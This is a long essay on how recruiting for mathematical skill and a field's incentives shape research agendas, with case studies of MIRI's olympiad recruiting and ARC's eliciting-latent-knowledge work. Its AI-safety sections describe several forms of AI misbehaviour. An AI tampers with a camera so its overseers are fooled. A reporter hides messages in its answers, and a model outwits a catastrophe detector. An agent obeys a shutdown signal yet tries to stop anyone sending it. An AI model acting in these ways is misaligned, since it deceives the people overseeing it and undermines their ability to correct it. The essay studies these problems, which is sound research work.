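Hard methods became popular partly because they catch mistakes. Economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, as Noy and Noy acknowledge, and more careful to state exactly how a proposed mechanism works. An economist writing in Quartz's *I was skeptical but now I’m convinced* compares a model to a map, which would be useless if it included every tree. Equations that include the important features can reveal indirect effects that a verbal argument would miss.

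The economist Bryan Caplan attacked "economath" and offered to explain its insights to any good undergraduate without the mathematics. Paul Krugman replied with an example from his own work on trade. In many industries a larger producer has lower costs, so production tends to gather in a few places. Krugman said the models generally undercut the intuitive case for using tariffs to keep such industries at home, because the countries that import the goods also benefit from concentrated production. In the discussion on Econlib (2013), a reader, Eric Falkenstein, objected that the whole idea would fit in a blog post. He may be right, but a result is much easier to explain in words once somebody has worked it out, and it is still unclear whether anyone would have trusted this one without the model.

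Mathematics has also exposed the limits of mathematical economics. In 2009 Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that under certain conditions, a risk of catastrophe makes standard cost-benefit analysis break down. He admitted that he didn't know how to answer the questions this raised, but argued that economists couldn't in good conscience treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero. A critic could have made the same complaint about climate models without mathematics, but Weitzman's version was harder for economists to dismiss because it used their own framework.

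The later turn toward data answers part of the criticism too. If economists had cared only about elegant theory, estimating the effects of class sizes or neighbourhoods probably wouldn't have become a route to the top of the discipline. But they brought a similar standard of exactness to this work. According to Noy and Noy, journals often judge an empirical paper more by how cleanly it isolates a cause than by whether the question matters. Clean designs work best for narrow policies and usually need large datasets, most of which begin in the 1980s or 1990s and cover rich countries. Economists therefore began to study the world more directly, but still avoided questions they couldn't test cleanly.

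### People and incentives

A survey by Andre and Falk, which Noy and Noy cite, found that a majority of economists wanted more interdisciplinary and risky research. A majority also wanted more work on important questions, even if the evidence about causes was somewhat weaker. Most economists would probably be content with what the journals publish if departments had hired only people who liked exact questions. Economists may say they want such work in a survey and then reject it as referees, but the results still suggest that many are following rules they would like to change.

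Economists' writing outside the journals is better evidence, because it shows what they do with their own time. By 2022 several prominent economists, including Philippe Aghion and Joseph Stiglitz, had written speculative papers about how advanced AI might transform economic growth or the distribution of income. All the papers of this kind that Noy and Noy list were still working papers or book chapters. These economists had made their careers in a mathematical profession and were still willing to take up a vague question about the future. Publication norms explain the gap between their interests and the journals' contents better than selection does. But famous economists with secure jobs can safely ignore the journals, and a doctoral student with the same interests might never start such a paper.

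Training complicates the comparison further. Orozco argues in *Mathematical training for economists* that the arrival of some mathematicians and physicists in the mid-twentieth century can't by itself explain why mathematics became so entrenched. Economists deliberately built a curriculum and wrote teaching materials that made mathematics central to becoming an economist. A student with no special liking for exact problems would have spent years learning to solve them, and much less time learning to interview people or work in an archive.

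Selection still matters, partly because it changes how people respond to incentives. In the earlier example, where the journal puts a weight of 0.4 on hardness, the ordinary economist chose to study hidden bank risks, for a reward of 6.2. A brilliant mathematician who could raise the hardness of the fees study from 8 to 10 would earn 6.4 for it, and so would choose it, even without liking fees or exact questions any more than the economist does. If the journal rewarded only importance, both would study hidden risks, so mathematical skill affects the choice here only by strengthening the effect of the journal's bias toward hardness.

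Economists selected for mathematical skill also become the editors and referees who decide what to reward, so some of the apparent effect of journals may be a delayed effect of earlier selection. The history of economics doesn't fully separate the two effects, but it suggests that incentives have more influence than selection over which kinds of exact methods are in fashion, since economists turned toward data while departments still selected for mathematics. Selection may help explain why the newly popular methods were also exact.

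If this account is right, a young technical field will neglect parts of its important topics more often than whole topics. Researchers will write a lot about the problem that worries everyone, but mostly about the parts that suit their methods. The other parts will appear in essays, talks and book chapters, often by the same people.

A change in what the field rewards should also change its methods before it changes who works in it. Researchers chosen for their skill at exact problems should then move to another kind of exact problem. If they instead readily take up ill-defined questions once they get credit for them, selection had little effect on which problems they chose.

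Early recruits will probably have more influence than later ones, because they will referee papers, award grants and interview the next applicants. A field that selects its first researchers with puzzles and later drops the test is likely to keep favouring exact work for years, until enough people with other tastes hold those positions.

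## MIRI and the search for olympiad-level mathematicians, 2012–2024

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, a small American charity, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, by which time its aim was "Friendly AI", an AI designed from the start so that its goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself. In June 2012 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, published two posts on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had started, about whom the institute wanted to hire and how it would find them. He was unusually open about wanting contest-level talent.

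### Superhero mathematicians

Muehlhauser (2012) wrote in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* that members of such a team would have to create a lot of new mathematics, so they should be highly intelligent and especially good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". He also wanted them to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed to reducing AI risk that Google or a hedge fund couldn't lure them away. He called these people "superhero mathematicians" and suspected that the number alive might be close to zero, mostly because of the commitment required.

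The institute would therefore have to create some. Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was even more fixed than the other traits, so the plan was to start by finding people who had it. The institute would then teach them about AI risk and rationality, keep those who became deeply committed, and give the most altruistic and determined of those a three-month trial.

It makes sense to select first for whatever can't be taught, but the list has no separate entry for philosophical skill or for formulating problems. The closest is rationality, which Muehlhauser wanted partly "to avoid philosophical confusions" and which the plan treats as trainable. If formulating problems is a separate talent and as hard to teach as mathematics, the plan would exclude people who had that talent but were good, not exceptional, at mathematics, before anyone assessed their other abilities.

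Muehlhauser's other post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), explains how the institute hoped to attract these people. He preferred them young because he thought the young were more open to radical ideas, less settled in careers and better at inventing mathematics. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which was popular in mathematics departments, was one of the best recruiting tools. With more money, the institute could sponsor the IMO and a programming contest for high-school students. It could also circulate a list of open problems in Friendly AI, so that even people who thought AI risk was unimportant would see "sexy, interesting problems" to work on.

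That last proposal is an early case of recasting, and unlike in the history of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a leader stated the motive. The list of problems was meant to attract even people who didn't worry about AI risk. Muehlhauser also believed that the work needed new mathematics, and gave this as the reason for recruiting mathematicians.

### What the commenters objected to

The sharpest objection was about the mix of skills. The plan seemed to call for one philosophically minded person like Yudkowsky, with everyone else focused on mathematics. A commenter asked who would catch that person's mistakes, and argued that if the institute couldn't recruit a second such person, that was reason enough not to build the team. The commenter was evidently Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money and decision theory, since he refers to Dai's essay *Shut Up and Divide?*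 as his own. He wanted each recruit to have a balance of skills, or at least the team to be evenly split, and he wanted people who strongly suspect that every idea has a flaw.

Another commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* complained that the institute's core staff nearly equated elite mathematical ability with philosophical ability. Someone replied that teaching more mathematics and science to people with philosophical talent may make them better philosophers, but people without that talent will "just become mathematicians and scientists". Nobody in the discussion had data on how often people have both talents.

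Others thought a contest was too narrow a filter. A commenter who had won a medal at an international science olympiad pointed out that many able people never hear of such contests, don't care to enter, or procrastinate. The medallist's teammates had gone into medicine "to make money", so medals seemed a poor sign of altruism. Another commenter noted that contestants spend years on artificial problems, which may not be the practice the institute needed. Someone quoted Thurston's comparison of contests with spelling bees. One commenter observed that many problems in Friendly AI weren't well defined yet, so the institute might do better with a generalist who knew a little about many mathematical tools and could recognise when one applied.

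Muehlhauser had asked for people at the medal-winning level, whether or not they had won a medal, and he invited critics to name a better predictor of raw mathematical ability. Someone suggested original research. A later commenter replied that few teenagers have done any, and that when they have, much of the credit belongs to the adviser who carefully selected the problem. That is a fair point about teenagers. It also shows why contests measure ability so cleanly, since everyone gets the same problems and nobody's score depends on having chosen a good one.

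The best defence came from Paul Christiano, then a research associate of the institute. (The comment is evidently his, because it responds in the first person to a remark about Christiano's influence.) He agreed that olympiads miss most people of comparable ability, but he thought they had far fewer false positives than almost any other outside indicator available before research careers begin. He had an IMO silver medal, but called himself a very marginal medallist who probably wouldn't have won it if things had gone slightly differently.

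Christiano's defence and the objection can both be right. If you have thirty places to fill and the thirty people you pick are good, it hardly matters that your filter misses thousands of others. Muehlhauser's team needed a rare combination of traits, so each suitable person it missed mattered more. Fewer than 300 people win an IMO medal in a typical year. If one in a hundred of them had all the other qualities (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), the institute would have at most three candidates a year, and it would have to compete with other employers for them.

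### The summer camp

Contest results were better suited to selecting students for a summer camp. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) began in 2012 as a free programme for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. The institute budgeted roughly $30,000 for it and filled it largely by writing directly to the students it wanted. Christiano wrote that the organisers had relied heavily on contests to screen students, partly because contests produced few false positives. The organisers also used them because contest students form a community that SPARC's instructors understood and had credibility in.

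The people choosing favored contest winners partly because they shared their background. This effect is a milder version of one Akerlof described in economics, and it would work the same way even if contest scores predicted nothing.

Each summer the camp took 30 to 35 students, most of them olympiad winners, for two weeks. It didn't lead directly into alignment work. Muehlhauser said that its first session would have no classes on existential risk. By 2016 and 2017 it had held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and related subjects, according to *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), but the instructors still didn't push students toward AI.

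Its director, Yan Zhang, thought that more mathematics was usually not what these students needed most. He taught social skills and sometimes led improvisation games, and an invited engineer gave a talk on the mistakes that mathematical people make later in life. The organisers also experimented with admitting excellent writers and original thinkers. Zhang told Davey that this had consistently worked well, because they "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have". This is a director's impression of his own programme, but he knew these students well and had no obvious reason to criticise selecting students by contest results.

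### How to trust a successor

The institute's most famous open problem began as a vague question about what would justify an AI in trusting a successor that reasons in much the same way it does. An AI that can rewrite its own program or build a better AI to replace it should first make sure that the successor will be safe. It can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because an AI that could would have little need for a smarter successor. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

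Yudkowsky and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, made the question exact by considering an idealised agent that acts only on formal proofs. In this setting, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, trusting later agents means being able to prove that their conclusions will be true. ("Tiling" refers to a pattern that repeats, here from one agent to the next.)

Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The first agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. The successor follows the same rule with the same T, but it has more computing power and will find proofs that the first agent can't. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". The first agent knows the successor's rule, so for any action b it can prove:

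$$\text{successor does } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{safe}(b)$$

What it wants to prove is that if the successor does b, then b is safe. To get there it needs one more step:

$$\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{safe}(b)$$

In words, if T proves that b is safe, then b really is safe. The first agent relies on T every time it acts, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove a statement of the form □P → P only when it can already prove P.

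The proof is short. Assume that T proves □P → P, and construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". (Logicians have a standard way to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.) Now reason inside T:

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves what L says, namely □L → P.
2. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it does so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. So T proves □L.
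3. From these two, T proves P. By the assumption, P is therefore true.
4. So if T proves L, then P. But that is exactly what L says, and T has just proved it.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and P follows.

The argument works for any P, so if T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove that 0 = 1.

The first agent can take the missing step for an action b only if it has already proved b safe on its own. This limitation, known as the Löbian obstacle, means it would have to examine each of the successor's possible actions in advance, which is what it was trying to avoid.

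A partial workaround starts with a system T₀ and lets T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀, but the successor then has a weaker system. If the same step is repeated up to T₁₀, an agent that uses T₁₀ can hand over to an agent that uses T₉, then to one that uses T₈, and so on. After ten handovers, the last agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor this way, so an AI meant to improve itself thousands of times needs a better method.

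Yudkowsky posted this problem on LessWrong in June 2013 as the second in a series of open problems in Friendly AI, a year after Muehlhauser had proposed writing such a list. A good logic student could start working on it the same afternoon they read it, without any interest in AI.

### "Crisp and mathy"

Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that the institute did not think the Löbian obstacle stood between humanity and safe AI, contrary to what many readers assumed. His remarks appear in Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), in which he and Muehlhauser defend their plans to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became one of the main funders of AI safety.

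Yudkowsky said that the obstacle might have a simple solution, or might never come up in the theory that eventually worked. He valued it as a way to get started on reflectivity, an agent's ability to reason about itself. "It's crisp and mathy, and people can work on it", he said, which made it extremely valuable because it was extremely difficult to separate out anything that other people could work on. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it wasn't a big obstacle and had assumed he meant a small one.

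Muehlhauser moved the institute's focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He said he did this partly because nobody else was making technical progress on Friendly AI, and partly because technical work attracted "higher-g thinkers" (g is psychologists' term for general intelligence) more easily than strategy did. He hoped that they would then think about strategy too, and was starting a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with some of the workshop participants. Steinhardt called this oversimplified, since people have different relevant skills, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

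So recruitment affected which problems the institute put forward, through its leaders' beliefs about what would attract the right people. This would have happened even if none of those people had joined.

It may also have affected what they left out. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn values from people when nobody has written them down. Yudkowsky agreed that this mattered, and could list things that nobody knew how to do even with unlimited computing power, but they were less crisp. His own proposal for what an AI should ultimately value, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, was already "off to the side" because it was too difficult for now. This looks like the pattern in economics, where researchers choose an important topic and work on the parts that suit their methods. But Yudkowsky had a reason that didn't depend on crispness.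 He expected specifying the values to be about 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent was building an AI that would still respect them after rewriting itself many times, and the Löbian obstacle belongs to that part.

### The shutdown button

Later in the meeting, the participants tried to come up with a new crisp problem. Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI that can modify itself but always keeps a working shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested modelling the AI as a program that reads a digit every thousand steps and halts if the digit is 1, which makes the problem exact and fairly easy to solve.

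Yudkowsky found Steinhardt's first proposal uninteresting. He objected that it described a feature of the machine the mind runs on, and that a capable mind would build itself another machine without that feature. He wanted an agent that pursues a goal, understands that being switched off will prevent it from reaching the goal, and still doesn't block the off button. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can but must halt when it gets the signal. Yudkowsky replied, and Steinhardt agreed, that this agent would obey the signal but do its best to prevent anyone from sending it.

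Steinhardt produced both versions in minutes, and both were well-posed. It took longer to notice that they left out what made the problem hard. An olympiad committee checks for this before contestants see the problem. Steinhardt eventually argued that the full problem depended on several others and was the wrong one to work on yet. This sounded to Yudkowsky like a complaint that the problem wasn't crisp enough. In 2015, Yudkowsky and three colleagues published a formal version, along with several attempted solutions, none of which met all their requirements.

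Amodei doubted that MIRI needed to do this preparation. He argued that if it explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, people would be smart enough to take it from there. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt sided with Yudkowsky, saying researchers were more likely to join in if someone else had already done 70 or 80 per cent of the work. Yudkowsky estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle was perhaps half the work, which would leave only the other half for people recruited to solve stated problems. These figures are guesses, but they are consistent with Simon's view that much of the effort in solving an ill-structured problem goes into giving it a structure.

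### The funder's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate, so it picked five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best, all in agent foundations, and had its technical advisers and outside experts review them. It then recommended a grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

The reservations were partly about quality. The advisers' overall impression was that the five results together were what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. That is a harsh verdict on a group that had set out to hire at the level of IMO medallists. But it is weak evidence about contest selection, because the team was small, worked outside a university, and studied questions that few other people had tried to formulate. Such work often looks thin beside results in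 a mature field.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) also records the advisers' view that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so that condition now looks much more likely to be met. Open Philanthropy made the grant for other reasons, including MIRI's early role in describing the problem of aligning an AI's values and the chance that its research would improve.

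The advisers had their own views about what alignment research should be. Four of them, including Amodei, had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant. They were well qualified to say whether agent foundations would help with neural networks, but their own paper set out the main alternative.

MIRI published its most admired result that same September. Logical induction addresses another question that had been vague, which is what it means to have reasonable degrees of belief about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues treated the reasoner as a bookmaker who posts a price on every statement. Its beliefs count as reasonable if no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited sum. Finding the right definition was a large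 part of the achievement. They also proved that such a reasoner exists and that it has many other desirable properties as a result, including a form of trust in its own future beliefs.

A machine learning researcher's very favourable review of this result helped change the funder's mind. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years and, looking back on 2016, again mentioned that the research's technical quality was difficult to judge. Funding evidently didn't push MIRI toward scorable problems in these years, since its largest institutional supporter increased its grant more than sevenfold even though it preferred a different agenda.

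### Deconfusion and the turn away from research

In November 2018 Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, named MIRI's kind of work "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where you can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which he thought had confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. Deconfusion is conceptual research almost by definition, because it starts from admitting that nobody yet knows how to ask the question properly. Mathematics is one sign that it has succeeded.

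By this time MIRI had stopped looking mainly for olympiad-level mathematicians. Soares's announcement described new research that relied heavily on programming and appealed for engineers. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to give programmers and other technically skilled people three to six months to move into AI safety. Open Philanthropy said a $2.65 million grant in 2019 would support, among other things, a summer fellows programme and workshops for computer scientists.

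MIRI's change in recruiting is weak evidence about whether selection had been steering its agenda, because its research directions changed at about the same time and the new directions seem to have come first. MIRI also decided to keep most of the new work private, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers chose different questions from the mathematicians. In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had made much less progress than it had hoped.

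In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would now prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Persuading governments takes very different skills from solving olympiad problems. Yudkowsky had by then also lost faith that recruiting talented people would solve the problem, and wrote in 2022 that paying famous geniuses from other fields wouldn't produce great alignment work.

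Work on the Löbian obstacle continued after MIRI lost interest in it. Abram Demski, one of MIRI's agent foundations researchers, left in August 2024 and looked for funding to continue independently. In November, he invited others to join his work on tiling (Demski, 2024, *Seeking Collaborators*). One reader raised a doubt much like those of 2013, that researchers could perhaps avoid the difficulty by assuming that part of the AI's learning algorithm stays fixed. The following March, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome instead of requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013, almost twelve years before this positive result, that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents would preserve their properties.

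### Who chose the questions

While much of AI research was pursuing benchmark scores, MIRI worked on what it means to trust a successor, to be uncertain about mathematics, or to accept being switched off. This counts against the idea that selecting puzzle-solvers drives a field away from conceptual questions, because MIRI, which sought olympiad-level mathematicians, should have been among the first to abandon them.

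One reason may be that MIRI never really carried out its plan. There seems to be no public count of medallists among its researchers, and Muehlhauser himself doubted that enough suitable people existed. Christiano had a medal, and his way of softening the Löbian obstacle came out of a workshop in November 2012. In his approach, a reasoner assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs but can know those probabilities only approximately. He later founded his own alignment organisation. He is a single case, and he solved part of a problem that others had posed and then posed new ones.

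A more important reason is that the recruits didn't set the agenda. Yudkowsky had worried about self-modifying AI for years before the 2012 posts, and he decided which problems went on the list. As long as he chose well, a preference among the staff for ready-made puzzles would do little harm to the choice of questions. But Dai's objection applies fully here, because if everyone else has been selected for solving the problems they're given, nobody is well placed to notice that the founder has given them the wrong ones. The advisers of 2016 thought that he had largely done this.

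The mathematical form is harder to attribute to a single cause. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would need near-certain guarantees at its core, and such guarantees require proofs. He would probably have wanted theorems even if he had been recruiting philosophers. But he chose the first theorem to present to other people because they could start working on it, and he openly said it might not matter.

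## The Alignment Research Center and the latent knowledge problem

MIRI stated its question about trusting a successor mathematically before it asked outsiders for help. Paul Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which asked for help with a problem that nobody had yet made fully precise. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train an AI model to report facts that its predictions depend on but that people can't observe. Researchers usually call this problem ELK. ARC gave outsiders an example to work on and a procedure for showing that a proposed solution fails.

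### A diamond in a vault

The example is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

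This search selects actions whose results look good on camera. Those actions may stop the thief, but they may also tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The information people need is therefore somewhere inside the predictor, and the task is to get it out. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled them too.

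UK AISI had difficulty with honesty because nobody agrees on a definition. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by narrowing the question. They counted a training method as a failure only if the model understands a question about something concrete, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and makes predictions that depend on the right answer. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but they left out unclear ones, such as someone replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years. People can then agree that a method has failed without first agreeing on what knowledge or lying is.

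### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method is a game with two roles, and one researcher can play both. A builder proposes a way to train the model, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it would go wrong. That world must be consistent but needn't be likely. If the builder can't find a flaw in it, the proposal fails and the builder needs another.

The first proposal in the ELK report is to add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. The builder trains the reporter on easy cases, where the AI running the vault is weak enough that people can follow everything that happens and label each scene correctly. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow. This is plausible because the predictor has already computed what is happening, and the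 reporter may only have to translate that into words.

The breaker first supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities attached. People use a different net. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

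The builder now has to say what a good reporter would do in this world. The reporter would find the diamond among the predictor's points in space and convert its position into one of the person's values. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker proposes another reporter, the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. In training, people labelled only scenes they understood, so their conclusions were always true. Both reporters therefore get every training question right, and training doesn't favour the translator. If people had mislabelled even a few scenes, the simulator would have scored higher, because it copies their mistakes.

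The two differ when a strong AI tampers with the camera in a way nobody could detect, with the translator reporting that the diamond is gone and the simulator reporting that it is safe. The proposal fails because training could produce the simulator, and the search would then again favour plans that fool people.

The builder's next idea is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the training labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates a better observer, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would pass training and still miss a flaw that no person could think of.

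When Steinhardt proposed easy versions of the shutdown problem in 2013, Yudkowsky had to explain each time what they left out. The breaker's role turns this kind of objection into a routine that others can learn. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones. It produces a result within hours, and quick results are part of the appeal of contest problems. But ELK has no assured solution, so it isn't a puzzle by Kuhn's standard. By the end of 2022, Christiano and colleagues hoped to be well on the way to either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

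### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in January 2022. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample published so far, even if it didn't solve the problem. An idea that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new insight to break. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

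The contest was also close to a job test. ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more. *ARC is hiring!* especially invited applications from people excited about "proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples" in the ELK report. It also mentioned people who already had ideas for ELK, "even if they don't work", whereas an olympiad can't reward instructive failures in this way.

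The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded no $50,000 prizes, but gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Most winning entries tried to change the training to favour the translator over the simulator. About half proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI, for example one that had to guess the predictor's internal state. The translator passes on real information about that state, so it should do better. The breaker replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Entrants then restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent. The breaker's last resort was a reporter that encoded messages in its answers about things nobody could check from the video, such as what is happening on the dark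 side of the moon.

Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalise abrupt changes in answer between nearly identical cases. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting a false picture in front of the camera, taking a second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth robbery, the picture goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, but the human simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe". However, a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the text slightly but the meaning greatly, so the translator's answers would change abruptly too.

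ARC had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised at how similar the entries were. The rules probably contributed, since everyone had to get past the same list of counterexamples, and ARC had told entrants that better training data alone was unlikely to work and that they should probably look inside the model. The precise problem statement let people submit nearly two hundred proposals within weeks, but it also led many of them to the same few ideas. The judging was less precise, and ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

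Nobody seems to have published a count of how many entrants went on to alignment work. The clearest case is Jacob Hilton, who shared $5,000 in the first round, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He was on ARC's permanent staff by 2023 and is now its vice-president of research. But the contest didn't bring him into AI, because he had already worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Several other winners were also insiders, including Abram Demski of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky, whose comments are acknowledged in the ELK report.

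### From the diamond to random networks

None of the entries solved ELK, and over the following year ARC moved to a more mathematical approach. On an ordinary day, the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the room. If researchers could explain why the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond on such days, they could check whether the same explanation applies to a new prediction. It would not apply to a prediction that depended on a hacked camera.

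This requires a definition of an explanation. A formal proof is too much to ask for a large neural network. ARC wanted something that a computer could check like a proof but that new information could overturn, and called it a heuristic argument. The starting point is the presumption of independence, which means treating events as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three things happen together, each with a chance of one in a million. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

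$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

If a further argument shows that the first two always occur together, the estimate rises to $10^{-12}$. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses the independent case to show why such arguments could be useful. Finding a catastrophe by running the model on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

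In 2025 ARC organised its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let M be a neural network and suppose we want its average output, E[M]. Running it on k random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of Var[M]/k, where Var[M] measures how much the output varies. The conjecture is that every network has a short explanation, π, from which an estimator G can do as well in about the same computing time:

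$$\left(G(\pi) - E[M]\right)^2 \le \frac{\text{Var}[M]}{k}$$

This first version has a trivial solution, because π could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, a random context, and required G to be accurate on average over all contexts. There are far too many contexts for π to contain an answer for each.

G must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. If G tries a hundred inputs and the output is 1 every time, it must not conclude that the output is usually 1 unless π gives a reason. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but considers its understanding of the word "formal enough to guide our research". The notes *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, written for people who want to work on the question, explain the word as "feels pretty different from sampling". So even after years of work to formalise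 the problem, newcomers have to learn part of it from people who already understand it.

People at ARC think the change has helped. *Competing with sampling* describes the progress in 2025 as the fastest its author had seen since interning there in 2022. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the principle has produced many concrete technical problems, and that progress on them has made the larger philosophical picture clearer. This is the opposite of the usual worry about puzzles, though it comes from people who chose to do this work.

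The downside is that some problems get set aside. *Competing with sampling* starts from a plan to build a detector for catastrophic outputs and train a model never to trigger it. The plan has two main difficulties: a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and catastrophes may be too rare to find by sampling. The 2025 work is about rare catastrophes. Fooling the detector is the diamond problem again, and ARC mostly leaves it for later.

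In 2026 ARC simplified the problem further for a public contest with prizes of at least $100,000, run with the competition company AIcrowd. Contestants had to predict each neuron's average activity in a network more accurately than sampling could with similar computing power. The networks were untrained, with random weights. AIcrowd says trained networks are the ultimate goal and calls random ones a "tractable setting" for developing the methods. ARC's own methods already beat sampling on very wide random networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

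A computer could score these entries, unlike those from 2022, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't rely on scores alone. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improved ARC's understanding. ARC warns that it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models, both of which can produce winning scores.

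### Whom the centre hires

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its hiring criteria as its research changed. In early 2022 it looked for creative people who had experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, and it was open to people with no research background. Applicants had a two-hour interview and a day on site. By 2023 the research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and ARC said it had a greater need for people trained in theory. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* lists a three-hour take-home test of "math and computer science puzzles", followed by a phone call and a day on site.

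ARC doesn't seem to have published any of the test's questions. A reader of *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* who asked whether ARC wanted olympiad-level theorists was told that the questions were generally easier than olympiad problems. ARC was ultimately interested in research ability rather than solving self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also looked at applicants' research records. It added that research ability is "unfortunately very hard" to assess. Christiano had defended olympiads in 2012 for producing few false positives, but his own organisation set easier questions and assessed applicants over a longer period. Most of the team now join first as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. ARC says that most successful candidates have a strong background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and that machine learning experience is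 welcome but not required.

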